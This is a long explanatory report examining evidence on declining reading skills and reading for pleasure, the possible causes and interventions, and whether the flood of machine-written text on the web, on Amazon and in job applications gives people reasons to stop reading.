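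The 9 percent is a share of answers, not students, although the OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026) refers to "the share of hasty readers". *PISA 2025 Report Highlights Persistent Education Challenges in Cyprus*, an article in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, gives the OECD average as 8.9 percent of responses and reports the highest figure, 24.9 percent, for Cyprus. The OECD counts students separately, using a warm-up exercise in which they read simple sentences and decide whether each makes sense. The share of students who rushed that exercise and got it wrong rose from almost 7 percent in 2018 to 11 percent in 2025.

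Both figures leave out rushed answers that happened to be right. If every question had four options, students who guessed would get a quarter right, so a 9 percent rate of fast wrong answers would imply that students had rushed about 12 percent of all answers (0.09 ÷ 0.75). The measure also rises a little when students get worse at reading, even if they work at the same speed, because more of their fast answers are wrong, but that alone is too small an effect to explain a near-doubling.

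PISA doesn't affect students' grades, so they have little reason to try hard, and the scores can suffer when they don't. The clearest case is Spain, where the OECD held back the 2018 reading results in November 2019 because some students had answered implausibly. Clavel, García-Crespo and Sanz San Miguel (2025), in *What happened with PISA 2018 in Spain?*, traced the problem to the warm-up exercise, which asked students to judge sentences such as "The window sang the song loudly" using yes and no buttons that stayed in the same place. In some regions, up to 15 percent of students tapped through all 22 sentences in under 22 seconds and got about half of them right.

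Many of these students could read well. About one in six of those with low scores on the sentences reached a high level in the next part of the test. This pattern was more common in schools that had moved their resit exams forward to June, near the time of the PISA test. Careless answers to the very easy warm-up sentences were enough to shift the published scores. When Clavel and colleagues compared regional averages with and without those sentences, the difference was largest in five regions, including Madrid and the Basque Country.

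Students in most countries reported making less effort in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022, which suggests that lower effort explains some of the wider decline. But the OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* describes several checks that count against it as the main cause. PISA randomly assigns students to take reading in the first or second hour. If students were tiring more easily than before, scores should have fallen most in the second hour, but in most cases they fell more among those who took reading first. Another check used a questionnaire that asks students how far they agree that they are lonely at school and that they make friends easily there. It makes little sense to agree strongly with both, but students who aren't paying attention tend to give every statement the same answer. Slightly fewer students did this in 2025 than in earlier years.

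The science results support the same conclusion. On average, they barely changed between 2022 and 2025, although the science test had no more effect on students' grades than the reading test. A general loss of interest in PISA should have lowered both. Schleicher adds that a separate test of nine- and ten-year-olds had already shown most of the falls in reading before those children reached PISA age, so the problem did not begin with teenagers' boredom during the exam.

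These checks don't rule out a narrower version of the explanation, that students may have lost patience with long texts in particular. Avvisati, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Item characteristics and test-taker disengagement in PISA*, examined the 2018 answers of almost 500,000 students and found that they guessed quickly or gave up more often when a question involved a long, complex text. Less skill and less patience would therefore both lower scores on the same questions. Reading scores also fell more in the later sections of the test than in the early ones, which fits with declining persistence.

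Schleicher concludes that the fall in reading mainly reflects a decline in focus and attention. The OECD's own chapter refers more cautiously to students' "capacity or willingness" to stay engaged with demanding texts, and the evidence supports that wording. Whether people are unable to follow long texts or unwilling to may matter little for the idea of a post-literate society, since they don't read them either way, but it matters a great deal for how schools should respond.

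### Adults and school leavers

The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, published in December 2024, tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. Over the previous decade, literacy had improved significantly only in Finland and Denmark, and had stagnated or declined everywhere else with comparable results. In the United States, the share of adults at the lowest literacy levels, who can at best find clearly marked information in short texts, rose from 19 percent in 2017 to 28 percent in 2023. Immigration and ageing may account for part of the change, because older people and people tested in a second language tend to score lower.

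Few of these adults are illiterate in the ordinary sense. In the OECD's *Do countries face different low-skill challenges?*, most adults with low skills got most questions about simple sentences right, but they read slowly and with effort, and made more mistakes. They can read a message or a label, but reading the words takes so much of their attention that they have less left for following a long argument. This is close to what "post-literate" describes, except that many of them may always have read this way.

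Reading scores among older students in American schools have fallen slowly over decades. On the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test with a 500-point scale, twelfth-graders (aged 17 and 18) averaged 3 points lower in early 2024 than in 2019 and 10 points lower than in 1992. Their average was the lowest on record, and about a third scored below the test's "basic" level. Seven of the 10 points were lost by 2019, before the pandemic and ChatGPT. The comparison with 1992 may slightly overstate the decline, because fewer teenagers now drop out, so the test includes weaker readers who would once have left school. Twelfth-graders a few months from graduation also have even less reason to try on the test than 15-year-olds do.

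Younger children may be doing better. The National Center for Education Statistics, which runs the American test, reported in 2026 that reading scores had improved among nine-year-olds, even though no more of them were reading for fun.

### English majors and *Bleak House*

*They Don't Read Very Well*, a small study published in 2024, has probably done more than any of these surveys to persuade people that students can no longer read. Susan Carlson, Ananda Jayawardhana and Diane Miniel gave 85 English majors at two regional universities in Kansas the first seven paragraphs of Charles Dickens's *Bleak House*. The students had 20 minutes to read the passage aloud, stopping as they went to put its sentences into plain English. They could use a dictionary, reference works and their own phones.

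The passage is difficult. It opens in a foggy, muddy London, where Dickens imagines meeting a dinosaur in the street, and moves to a court where lawyers are arguing over an endless case. The researchers recorded the sessions. One student read that a lawyer had "great whiskers" and thought there was an animal in the room. The researchers sorted the students into three groups by how much they understood. They classed 49 of the 85 (58 percent) as problematic readers, who could follow very little, and 32 (38 percent) as competent readers, who understood some of the passage but missed a good deal. The other 4 were proficient.

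Weak readers tended to reduce a long sentence to a vague phrase and move on. Looking up a word seldom helped because they couldn't fit the definition back into the sentence. Of the steps above, they had trouble with vocabulary and inference, so they never built a model of the scene that they could correct as they read on.

The researchers tested the students between January and April 2015, nine years before they published the results and more than seven years before ChatGPT came out, so generative AI can't have affected the results. Smartphones could have, since many of these students would have had one in their teens. But the study can't show that they did, because it has no earlier group for comparison, and English majors in Kansas might have done just as badly in 1985.

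Parts of the task would also have hurt anyone's score. Reading aloud to a stranger is distracting, and a modern American is unlikely to know what a Lord Chancellor is or when Michaelmas term ends. The baseball experiment suggests that such gaps in knowledge can make a decent reader look like a poor one. The students weren't especially strong either, with an average reading score of 22.4 out of 36 on the ACT, a college entrance test. Still, they had chosen to study English literature and could look things up, so it is fair to find the result dismaying. It is evidence of low skill in one place in 2015, but it can't show whether skills have declined.

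### Does literacy change how people reason?

The larger fear, which goes back to Ong, is that people who read less will also reason less well. His main evidence came from Alexander Luria, whose question about white bears sharply divided peasants in Central Asia in the early 1930s. The details make the result look less like a failure of logic. Peasants who could not read did much better when a problem concerned things they knew, such as where cotton will grow. When asked about the bears, one man told Luria that he had never seen a white bear and so could not say, but that he would believe someone old and experienced who had. This was a sensible rule about evidence. He declined to accept a stranger's premise and reason from it regardless of whether it was true, which is something schools teach people to do.

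Luria's comparison can't separate the effects of reading from those of schooling. The peasants who solved the problems had taken classes, and many also worked on the new collective farms, where they planned work with other people and discussed matters beyond their village. Any of these could have made the difference, and Luria credited the social upheaval as a whole.

Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found a way to separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling. In the 1970s they worked among the Vai people of Liberia, who have had their own script since the early nineteenth century. Vai people usually learned it outside school, from a friend or relative, and used it to write letters and keep accounts. Others learned to read Arabic by memorising the Qur'an, and others learned English at government schools. Some read more than one script and many read none, so Scribner and Cole could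 compare people who could read but had never been to school with neighbours who could not read.

*The Psychology of Literacy* (1981) reported that people who could read only Vai did no better than people who could not read on most tests of logic, memory and sorting objects into categories. Schooling in English made a difference, especially to how well people could explain their answers. Each kind of literacy brought narrower benefits that matched how people used it. Vai readers were better at explaining a board game to someone who couldn't see the board, which resembles writing a letter to someone far away. People who had memorised the Qur'an were better at learning a growing list of words in order.

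The Vai study is strong evidence against the idea that an alphabet or a script alone transforms the mind, but weaker evidence about books. The Vai used their script mostly for short, practical texts, so the study could not test what a lifetime of reading long ones adds. If the benefits of long texts are similarly narrow, people who give them up would lose the particular skills they exercise, such as keeping track of a long argument and checking its parts against each other. They would still be able to reason about the things they know, as Luria's peasants could about cotton.

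## What caused the decline before generative AI, and has anything reversed it?

Generative AI can't have started the decline. Americans have been reading less for pleasure since 2004, and average reading scores in the OECD have been falling since 2012, but ChatGPT only came out in November 2022. Phones are a more likely cause, and schools probably contributed, but there is less experimental evidence on either than public debate suggests. Some reading programmes have produced small gains in randomised trials.

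### The order of events

| Year | Reading | Technology and schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Daily reading in the US peaks at 28% | |
| 2007 | | Apple releases the first iPhone |
| 2012 | OECD reading scores peak at 501 | Nearly half of American adults own a smartphone |
| 2016 | 58.6% of British children enjoy reading | |
| 2017 | US reading time levels off at about 16 minutes a day | TikTok launches outside China |
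| 2020 | | Schools close in the pandemic |
| 2022 | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT in November |
| 2025 | OECD reading scores are down to 466; 32.7% of British children enjoy reading | |
| 2026 | 36.1% of British children enjoy reading | Britain holds a National Year of Reading |

The two OECD averages come from the Reuters report *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (Thomas, 2026). The OECD's average of 463 is for a slightly different group of 35 countries. Only about 14 of the 35 points lost since 2012 were lost after ChatGPT's release.

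AI may still have sped up the decline. The OECD average fell by about 1 point a year between 2015 and 2018, nearly 3 a year between 2018 and 2022, and nearly 5 a year between 2022 and 2025. The decline was already accelerating before students had chatbots, and it accelerated further afterward. But the share of Americans who read for leisure on a given day was 16 percent in both 2023 and 2025.

### What a displacement claim must show

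People who blame a device for the decline usually mean that it displaced reading, taking up time that would have gone to books. A rise in screen time alongside a fall in reading doesn't prove this, because the time could have come out of television, sleep or work, and the people who took up the device may not be the ones who stopped reading. Even if they are, they may have already been bored with books and just found something else to do.

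Americans read for an average of only 23 minutes a day in 2004, so most of the hours they now spend on phones must have come from something else. The economist Scott Wallsten's *What Are We Not Doing When We're Online* (2013) estimated where online time came from, using American time-use diaries from 2003 to 2011. Each extra minute of online leisure went with 0.29 fewer minutes of other leisure, about half of it television, 0.27 fewer minutes of work and 0.12 fewer minutes of sleep. But if only 4 percent of three hours on a phone came out of reading, people would read 7 minutes less a day, which equals the whole American decline since 2004.

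In 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, which freed about an hour a day. The users spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. This suggests that people don't automatically go back to books when a distraction disappears, although four weeks may be too short for someone who lost the habit of reading years ago.

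### Television

Cees Koolstra and Tom van der Voort followed 1,050 Dutch primary-school children for three years in a study published in 1996. Those who watched more television later read fewer books, apparently because they came to like books less and found it harder to concentrate on them. The researchers couldn't control how much each child watched, so differences between families may explain part of the result.

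American cities got television at different times in the 1940s and 1950s, partly because the government stopped licensing new stations between 1948 and 1952. In 2008, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used these differences as a natural experiment, comparing the later test scores of children who had television before starting school and children who did not. An extra year of television raised scores by about 0.02 of a standard deviation, which is close to nothing. Television may therefore have reduced how much children read without making them worse at it, at least in the 1950s.

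Newer studies are less reassuring, but they mostly report correlations. World Culture Pictorial describes a JAMA Pediatrics analysis of 58 studies that linked more television, video games and leisure internet use to lower reading and maths scores, but found no such link for total screen time. Americans watched about 2.6 hours of television a day in 2004 and watch about the same now, so television can't have caused the recent American decline by taking up more time, whatever effect it had earlier.

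### Smartphones and short video

Shelley (2026), in *The global reading crisis that started with smartphones*, dates the fall in children's reading to 2011 and argues that it mirrors the rise in smartphone use. Shelley runs the publisher Hachette, so he has an interest in blaming something other than books. The date fits the OECD scores well but other figures less closely, since American adults began reading less three years before the iPhone was released.

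According to *Reading for Pleasure*, a report by the House of Commons Education Committee, 51 percent of British children enjoyed reading in 2005, and the share was higher in 2016, when most teenagers had smartphones. But the share who read daily fell from 38.1 to 32.0 percent over the same years, so something may well have been competing for children's time.

Short video came too late to explain much of the American decline, because reading time had levelled off by the time TikTok launched outside China. It could have contributed to the fall in PISA scores, most of which came after 2018. Schleicher says the share of students who browse social networks for more than an hour a day has risen by almost six percentage points since 2022, but he says only that screens "may be displacing" deeper reading. In Smithsonian magazine's *Reading for Pleasure Has Declined by a ‘Deeply Concerning’ 40 Percent*,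 Jill Sonke, who worked on the American study of daily reading, describes the link with digital media as a correlation.

The same article cites the researcher Gloria Mark, who found that people's attention spans on screens fell from about two and a half minutes in 2004 to 47 seconds in 2016. On a screen, something else is always a click away, and people might concentrate for much longer on a book. Noah Castelo and colleagues offered better evidence in 2025 with a randomised experiment that blocked mobile internet on volunteers' phones for two weeks. The volunteers got better at a test of sustained attention and spent more time seeing people, exercising and being outdoors. This suggests that phones probably make it harder to concentrate, but that the effect is at least partly reversible.

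Between 2018 and 2025, PISA reading scores fell most among the best-off quarter of students, which narrowed their lead over the poorest quarter from 88 points to 77. If poverty or school closures were the main cause, poorer students should have lost more. The result fits displacement, since better-off children may have had more reading to give up. Øystein Hernæs, Simen Markussen and Knut Røed found a similar pattern when cable television spread unevenly across Norway. Boys who grew up with more of it did worse on cognitive tests, and the estimated losses were largest for those from educated families.

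### Excerpts and whole books

In *The Great Reading Recession*, Hendrick (2026) doubts that screens are the whole explanation, because Singapore has the world's highest reading scores despite some of the highest smartphone use. But a high score doesn't show whether smartphones contribute to a decline, and Singapore's score also fell by 8 points between 2022 and 2025. Hendrick blames lessons that treat reading as a set of skills to practise on any passage, and so neglect the knowledge readers need to understand it.

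He makes a better comparison within Britain. Reading scores have held up in England, which adopted phonics and a knowledge-rich curriculum, but not in Wales or Scotland, where children have much the same phones and television. The school systems differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the curriculum was responsible. But it suggests that schools can protect reading skills even while children lose interest, since enjoyment of reading fell steeply in Britain over the same decade.

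A school lottery provides stronger evidence that knowledge matters. David Grissmer and colleagues (2023) followed 2,310 children whose parents applied to nine Colorado charter schools that taught a knowledge-rich curriculum. The schools had more applicants than places, so they drew names at random. Children who attended scored nearly half a standard deviation higher in reading. That is a very large gain, but the curriculum may not explain all of it, because those children also got a different school.

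The evidence on excerpts is weaker. In a 2024 EdWeek Research Center survey of about 300 American teachers of children aged 8 to 14, 17 percent said they mainly taught whole texts, while 49 percent combined them with excerpts. This shows that excerpts are common, but not that they have made children worse readers.

Jo Westbrook and colleagues came closer to testing this in England in 2019. They asked 20 teachers to read two challenging novels from start to finish with 12- and 13-year-olds over 12 weeks. On average, the pupils made 8.5 months of progress in comprehension, and the weaker readers made 16 months. Every class read whole novels, though, so the study can't show whether excerpts would have worked as well. Pupils who score badly on one test tend to do better on the next, even without help, which probably inflated the weaker readers' gains.

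### The pandemic

School closures did some damage. Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues combined 42 studies from 15 countries in 2023 and found that pupils had fallen behind by about 0.14 of a standard deviation, with smaller losses in reading than in maths. But reading scores were already falling before 2020, and Schleicher reports no simple relation between how long a country closed its schools and how its reading scores changed. Scores also fell after 2022, when schools were open again. However, students who took PISA in 2025 had been about ten when schools closed, so some of them may have missed the practice they needed to move on to longer books.

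### Reading on paper and on screens

Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have compared how well people understand the same kind of text on paper and on a screen. They agree on a small advantage for paper:

- The review by Delgado and colleagues put it at 0.21 of a standard deviation. The advantage was larger when readers were short of time.
- Virginia Clinton (2019) put it at 0.25 across 33 studies. It was 0.32 for informational texts but only 0.04 for stories.
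- May Irene Furenes and colleagues (2021) found an advantage of 0.25 among children aged one to eight when the digital book was nearly identical to the printed one.

An effect of 0.21 would put a typical person reading on a screen at about the 42nd percentile of people who read on paper. This is a modest loss for a single sitting, and Clinton's result suggests that someone who reads novels on an e-reader loses almost nothing. However, university researchers told the Education Committee that research on older children was not well developed.

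Most countries switched the PISA test from paper to computers in 2015, which may also have affected the trend. John Jerrim and colleagues (2018) found that students in trials in Germany, Ireland and Sweden scored lower on the computer version. The OECD adjusted for this, but probably not completely, so part of the small fall between 2012 and 2015 may come from the switch. The switch can't account for the 28 points lost since 2015, because most students used computers in every round from 2015 on.

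### Britain's National Year of Reading

British children's reading rose in 2026 during a national campaign, but it's too early to credit the campaign. According to The Bookseller's *The green shoots of a reading recovery should embolden us* (2026), the National Year of Reading began in January, and the National Literacy Trust surveyed children between January and mid-March, so some children answered when the campaign had barely started.

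The gains also only partly match the campaign's priorities, which are boys aged 10 to 16, disadvantaged families and children under five. The National Literacy Trust's *Children and young people's reading in 2026* (2026) shows the largest rises among 14- to 18-year-olds, a group that includes some of the targeted boys. Poorer pupils gained much less. In *New National Literacy Trust report finds rise in some children's reading*, Reece (2026) reports that enjoyment of reading rose from 31.0 to 32.1 percent among pupils on free school meals and from 33.0 to 37.3 percent among other pupils. Among boys aged five to eight, it fell from 58.8 to 56.3 percent.

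The Department for Education's *Children* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, reports that 2.1 million children had taken part in the campaign's events or activities. That figure doesn't show whether the campaign affected their reading. A fairer test would compare changes in reading at schools that joined with changes at similar schools that did not. The department has commissioned an independent evaluation, due in 2027. Its independence matters because the National Literacy Trust both runs the campaign and conducts the survey.

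The charity also reports that 77 percent of the children who were least engaged at the start of its school programmes came to enjoy reading more. Like Westbrook's weaker readers, these children started from a low point, so some would have improved anyway, and there was no comparison group to show how many.

Britain held similar campaigns in 1998 and 2008, but the early education minister, Olivia Bailey, told MPs that the progress they made was "not necessarily sustained". The Education Committee wanted a decade of reading, backed by a national strategy. The government rejected the strategy in November, as Tes' *Reading for pleasure strategy rejected by DfE* (2026) reports.

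### Phone bans and Swedish textbooks

Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy (2016) studied 91 English secondary schools and found that exam results rose by about 6 percent of a standard deviation after schools banned phones. The weakest pupils gained about 14 percent of a standard deviation, while the strongest gained nothing. Dany Kessel and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis in Sweden and found no effect. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 30 English schools and found that pupils at the stricter ones did no better in English or maths and spent no less time on their phones over the whole day.

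These studies measured attainment, so they can't show whether pupils read more books. Some American school districts reported more library loans after banning phones in 2025, which is encouraging, but pupils may not finish the books they borrow. School bans also cover only part of the day. Students spend about an hour a day on devices for leisure at school, according to the education news site K-12 Dive, while Thomas puts their total leisure use at 3.4 hours on a weekday. The OECD suggests limiting phone use unrelated to lessons but doesn't endorse a ban. Britain's planned ban on social media for under-16s, announced in June 2026, would be a bigger test because it would also affect evenings and weekends.

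Sweden has gone further in changing what pupils read from. In 2023 its government began giving schools extra money for printed textbooks and dropped a requirement for preschools to use digital devices. Sweden's PISA reading scores fell by 21 points between 2022 and 2025, compared with 14 across the OECD. The drop isn't a fair measure of the policy, because the students tested were already about 13 when it began. Children who started school in 2023 won't reach PISA age until the early 2030s, but tests of younger pupils should make it possible to judge the policy sooner.

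### Randomised trials of reading programmes

In the Philippines, Ama Baafra Abeberese, Todd Kumler and Leigh Linden (2014) randomly chose half of 100 schools for a 31-day reading campaign. The chosen schools received storybooks, and their teachers learned to build lessons and games around them. Fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.13 of a standard deviation, and the children also read more at home. Three months later, the gain in scores had shrunk to 0.06.

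In a longer programme, Richard Allington and colleagues (2010) let 852 randomly selected pupils from 17 high-poverty American primary schools choose a dozen books to keep at the start of each summer for three years. By the end, these pupils read more in the holidays than a control group of 478 and scored 0.14 of a standard deviation higher in reading. The OECD's loss of 28 points since 2015 is about twice as large, at a little under 0.3 of a standard deviation.

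Accelerated Reader, a commercial programme that matches pupils to books and quizzes them afterwards, raised reading scores by 0.24 of a standard deviation in a trial with 349 pupils aged 11 and 12 at four English schools. A later, larger trial in 181 primary schools found no benefit. Those pupils were younger, and many of the control schools probably had reading schemes of their own.

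## Does machine-written text give people reasons to stop reading?

Machine-written text gives people good reason to be choosier about what they read, and in principle it could make unfamiliar writing a waste of their time. AI has added a great deal of text to the web and to Amazon, but there is much less evidence that people have stopped reading because of it.

### What a long text used to show

Until recently, a long and fluent text was a sign that someone had spent hours on it. It might still be wrong or dull, but people with nothing to say seldom made the effort. Economists call this a costly signal, an action that observers can learn from because it is harder for some people than for others. A chatbot can write twenty fluent pages in a minute or two, so readers can no longer judge from length and polish whether a writer was careful.

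Readers who can't tell machine-written text from human writing may read everything less closely, or not start at all. Careful writers then lose readers even though their work is as good as before, and some will decide the effort isn't worth it. If they stop writing, the average text gets worse and more readers give up. The economist George Akerlof described a similar spiral in the market for used cars in 1970. Buyers who can't tell a sound car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so the owners of sound cars stop selling.

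Matthew Kirschenbaum gave an early version of the argument in *Prepare for the Textpocalypse*, published less than four months after ChatGPT's release. He imagined programs endlessly prompting one another and filling the web with "gray goo", until human-written documents became rarities to preserve, like a calligrapher's pen strokes. His word processor recorded 941 minutes of editing on the essay. He did not think ChatGPT could have done the work better, but he worried that "it may not matter", since readers see only the finished page and not the time spent on it.

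A month later, in The Scholarly Kitchen's interview *Textpocalypse* (2023), he predicted that within ten years readers would not know whether a person or a machine had written a text, and would not much care. He called this answer deliberately provocative. The prediction counts against the lost-signal argument, because readers who don't care who wrote a text have no reason to stop reading when they can't tell.

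### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show when the argument works. Suppose a text takes 20 minutes to read. A good text is worth 60 minutes of the reader's time, a poor one is worth nothing, and the reader can't tell them apart in advance. If a share *p* of the texts are good, the average gain from reading one is 60*p* − 20 minutes, so reading is worthwhile when more than a third are good.

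| Texts on offer | Share that are good | Average gain from reading one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 texts, 50 of them good | 1 in 2 | 10 minutes |
| AI adds 200 poor texts | 1 in 6 | −10 minutes |
| AI adds 200 texts, half of them good | 1 in 2 | 10 minutes |
| AI adds 200 good texts | 5 in 6 | 30 minutes |
| A trusted editor's selection | 4 in 5 | 28 minutes |

The second row still has the 50 good texts, but a reader choosing at random would do better to stop reading. Adding just 50 poor texts, rather than 200, would lower the good share to a third, at which point reading is no longer worthwhile.

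The last row shows how selection by an editor, a publisher or a well-read friend can restore the reader's gain. If four in five of an editor's choices are good, the reader gains more from them than from the original pile, however many poor texts lie outside the selection. Choosing familiar authors helps in the same way. Skimming can help too. If two minutes were enough to recognise a good text for certain, the reader would gain about 4.7 minutes for each text skimmed (40 ÷ 6 − 2), even with only one good text in six.

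The result also depends on the quality of the added texts, not on who or what wrote them. If more than a quarter of the 200 new texts were good, reading at random would still be worthwhile. But even then, the 50 good texts by people could lose readers, because readers might spend their time on good machine-written texts instead.

### How much of the web is machine-written

Estimates of how much text is machine-written rely on detectors, programs that look for wording patterns more common in AI prose. Researchers can measure a detector's false alarms by running it on pages from before ChatGPT, and its misses by running it on text they know AI produced.

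*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of the web, sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl, a public archive. It combined two detectors and corrected for false positives and false negatives. It estimates that about 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

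The Pew Research Center's estimate is less than half that of Visokay and colleagues. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026, and on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. They used one of the same detectors but reported the share of pages it flagged without correcting for its errors. Pew's focus on English can't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. Both teams found a steep rise, so the trend is clearer than the current level.

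These figures are shares of pages and don't account for how many people read each page. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on 27.5 percent of pages on the least-linked sites, compared with 11.6 percent on the most-linked ones. Most of the least-linked sites belong to small businesses, local groups and individuals. In the Pew study, the detector flagged about 1 percent of pages on American university and government sites, not much more than the roughly 0.5 percent it flagged before ChatGPT existed. Someone who mostly visits well-known sites will see much less AI text than the overall share suggests.

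New articles contain more machine-written text. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing agency Graphite ran three AI detectors on 55,400 English articles and lists. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, 36 percent of new articles were mainly AI-written, and the share has stayed at about half since early 2025. The AI-written share of all web pages can still rise, because so much of the web is older text. Graphite suspects that the share of new articles stopped growing because AI-written articles do badly in search, and it cites its own separate finding that they seldom appear in Google's results. If that is right, search engines already do some of the sorting that the invented reader needed.

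American newspapers used less AI, at least in the summer of 2025. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 9 percent of about 186,000 articles from 1,500 newspapers as partly or wholly AI-generated. The rate was 1.7 percent at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent at smaller ones. When the researchers checked facts, they found invented claims in 41 percent of the articles that the detector had labelled as AI-generated. Fluent prose hides this sort of fault, and readers had little warning, since only 7 of 200 flagged articles disclosed the use of AI.

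### The threefold rise in Amazon releases

Press reports, including a New York Times article quoted in FlowingData's *Generated book slop* (2026), say that the number of new e-books on Amazon each month has tripled since ChatGPT came out. The figure comes from *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), in which the economists Reimers and Waldfogel used Amazon's search page to count new English-language e-books in 30 categories, month by month. They found about 100,000 a month from 2020 to mid-2022 and more than 300,000 at the peak in late 2025.

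The claim is therefore accurate for Amazon e-books if the comparison starts in early 2022. According to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, releases had already reached about 120,000 a month by late 2022, so measured from then, the rise would be about two and a half times. The counts are approximate because Amazon rounds large search results to the nearest 10,000. Reimers and Waldfogel also left out May 2024 because the search gave oddly large numbers. Amazon told The New York Times that its internal figures did not show that much growth, but would not share them.

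Other records show the rise late or not at all. American copyright registrations barely changed between 2020 and 2024, and the number of new books with an ISBN, the standard book number, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. Many people who publish their own e-books use neither system, so a boom on Amazon could easily be missing from these records. The growth also varied by category. Monthly releases of travel books rose about ninefold between 2022 and 2025, while releases of literature and fiction rose by about a third.

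Reimers and Waldfogel ran Pangram's AI detector on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books. The share with AI text was close to zero until 2022, reached 30 percent during 2023 and passed 60 percent during 2025. A rough estimate that doesn't use the detector gives a similar result. If people had kept writing 100,000 books a month and AI accounted for all the growth, two-thirds of the 300,000 monthly books would be AI books.

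Readers ignored most of these books. After adjusting for category and publication date, AI books received about 61 percent fewer ratings than other books, and their average star ratings were lower. But a few found an audience, and Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised the total benefit to readers by about 7 percent in 2025. That gain is small compared with the tripling of supply, but it fits the version of the example in which readers have some way of sorting books. The share of Americans who read for pleasure on a given day held steady between 2023 and 2025, while AI's share of new e-books doubled.

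Writers may have done worse than readers. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels, mostly romance, fantasy, crime and science fiction, for AI-generated text. A fifth of the books were more than 25 percent AI text. These books accounted for only 12 percent of sales around their launch, but their share of all sales in the sample grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by mid-2026.

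Books with no AI text also began to earn less. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that these books' revenue from advance orders and the first 90 days on sale was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. The exception was the group containing fantasy and horror, which AI text reached last and where revenue per book rose by 35 percent. This fits the prediction that careful writers lose their reward, although a surge of new books by people could have had the same effect. These authors lost money because readers bought other books, some of them partly machine-written, whereas in the lost-signal argument, readers stop buying.

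So far the lower earnings have not driven established authors away. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who had published before ChatGPT released more books from 2024 on. Authors may take years to respond to lower earnings, and some write for reasons other than money.

### Whether readers can tell, and whether they mind

Some people can recognise AI prose very well. In 2025 Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer gave readers 300 non-fiction articles and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one. The majority vote of five people who often used AI for their own writing was wrong about only one article. People who seldom used it did little better than chance. This suggests that people can learn the skill by using chatbots.

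Most readers probably lack the experience to recognize machine-written text. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) showed 1,634 people poems by well-known poets and ChatGPT's imitations of them. Participants identified the source correctly 46.6 percent of the time, slightly less often than if they had guessed. In a small test reported in *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025), people had to pick the AI-written news snippet out of four options. They were wrong more often than right, as they would have been by guessing, but they most often chose the snippet written by a person.

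One study found that even trained writers can prefer AI-written literary fiction to human work. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (2025) asked graduates of leading writing programmes to write short passages imitating famous authors, and had AI models do the same. Other writers from such programmes then compared the passages without knowing which were AI-written. They clearly preferred the human versions when the AI worked from ordinary instructions. After the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works, about two-thirds of the trained writers preferred the AI versions, according to Cooperman (2026) in *The Quiet Revolution That Is Rendering Us Illiterate*.

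The novelist Vauhini Vara repeated the test on herself. She had a model trained on her published work write versions of four passages from her unfinished novel, and several friends failed to pick out her own version in all four. The authors imitated in the first study were less impressed, and Sigrid Nunez said neither the style nor the sensibility was hers.

The passages in the study were at most 450 words long, so the study can't show whether a machine could hold a reader's interest for a whole novel. It also found that detectors caught almost all of the AI passages written from ordinary instructions but only about 3 percent of those from the specially trained models. If more authors start training models this way, estimates of how much AI text is in books will be too low.

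Readers often judge a text more harshly when they think AI was involved. In a second experiment by Porter and Machery, people who were told a poem was by AI rated it lower than people who were told it was by a person, whether or not AI had written it. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found a similar effect with news headlines in a study of almost 5,000 people in Britain and the United States. An "AI-generated" label made people think a headline was less accurate and made them less willing to share it, even if it was true or a journalist had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling the headline false.

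Labels could therefore restore part of the lost signal, but only if they are honest, and authors who expect lower ratings have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. Amazon requires authors to tell it about AI-generated content but doesn't tell customers. Kirschenbaum expects some publishers to brand their books "100% human", much as food is labelled organic. Anyone can print those words, so the label would mean little unless somebody checked the claim.

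### Cover letters as a test of lost signals

Job applications provide the clearest test, because a cover letter has little purpose except to show something about its writer. Two teams of economists used records from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers reply with a price and a written proposal. In April 2023 the site gave some paying members a button that writes the proposal.

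In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs from 2021 to 2024. They used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, such as whether the writer had read the details and understood the task. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal usually produced a better-fitting one, and those who put in more effort tended to do good work after hiring. Employers seem to have known this. A proposal one standard deviation better than average improved a worker's chances as much as a price cut of about $26, when the average asking price was $149.

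By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement was worth only about $15. A well-tailored proposal no longer predicted that a hired worker would finish the job successfully. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer to write scored slightly worse.

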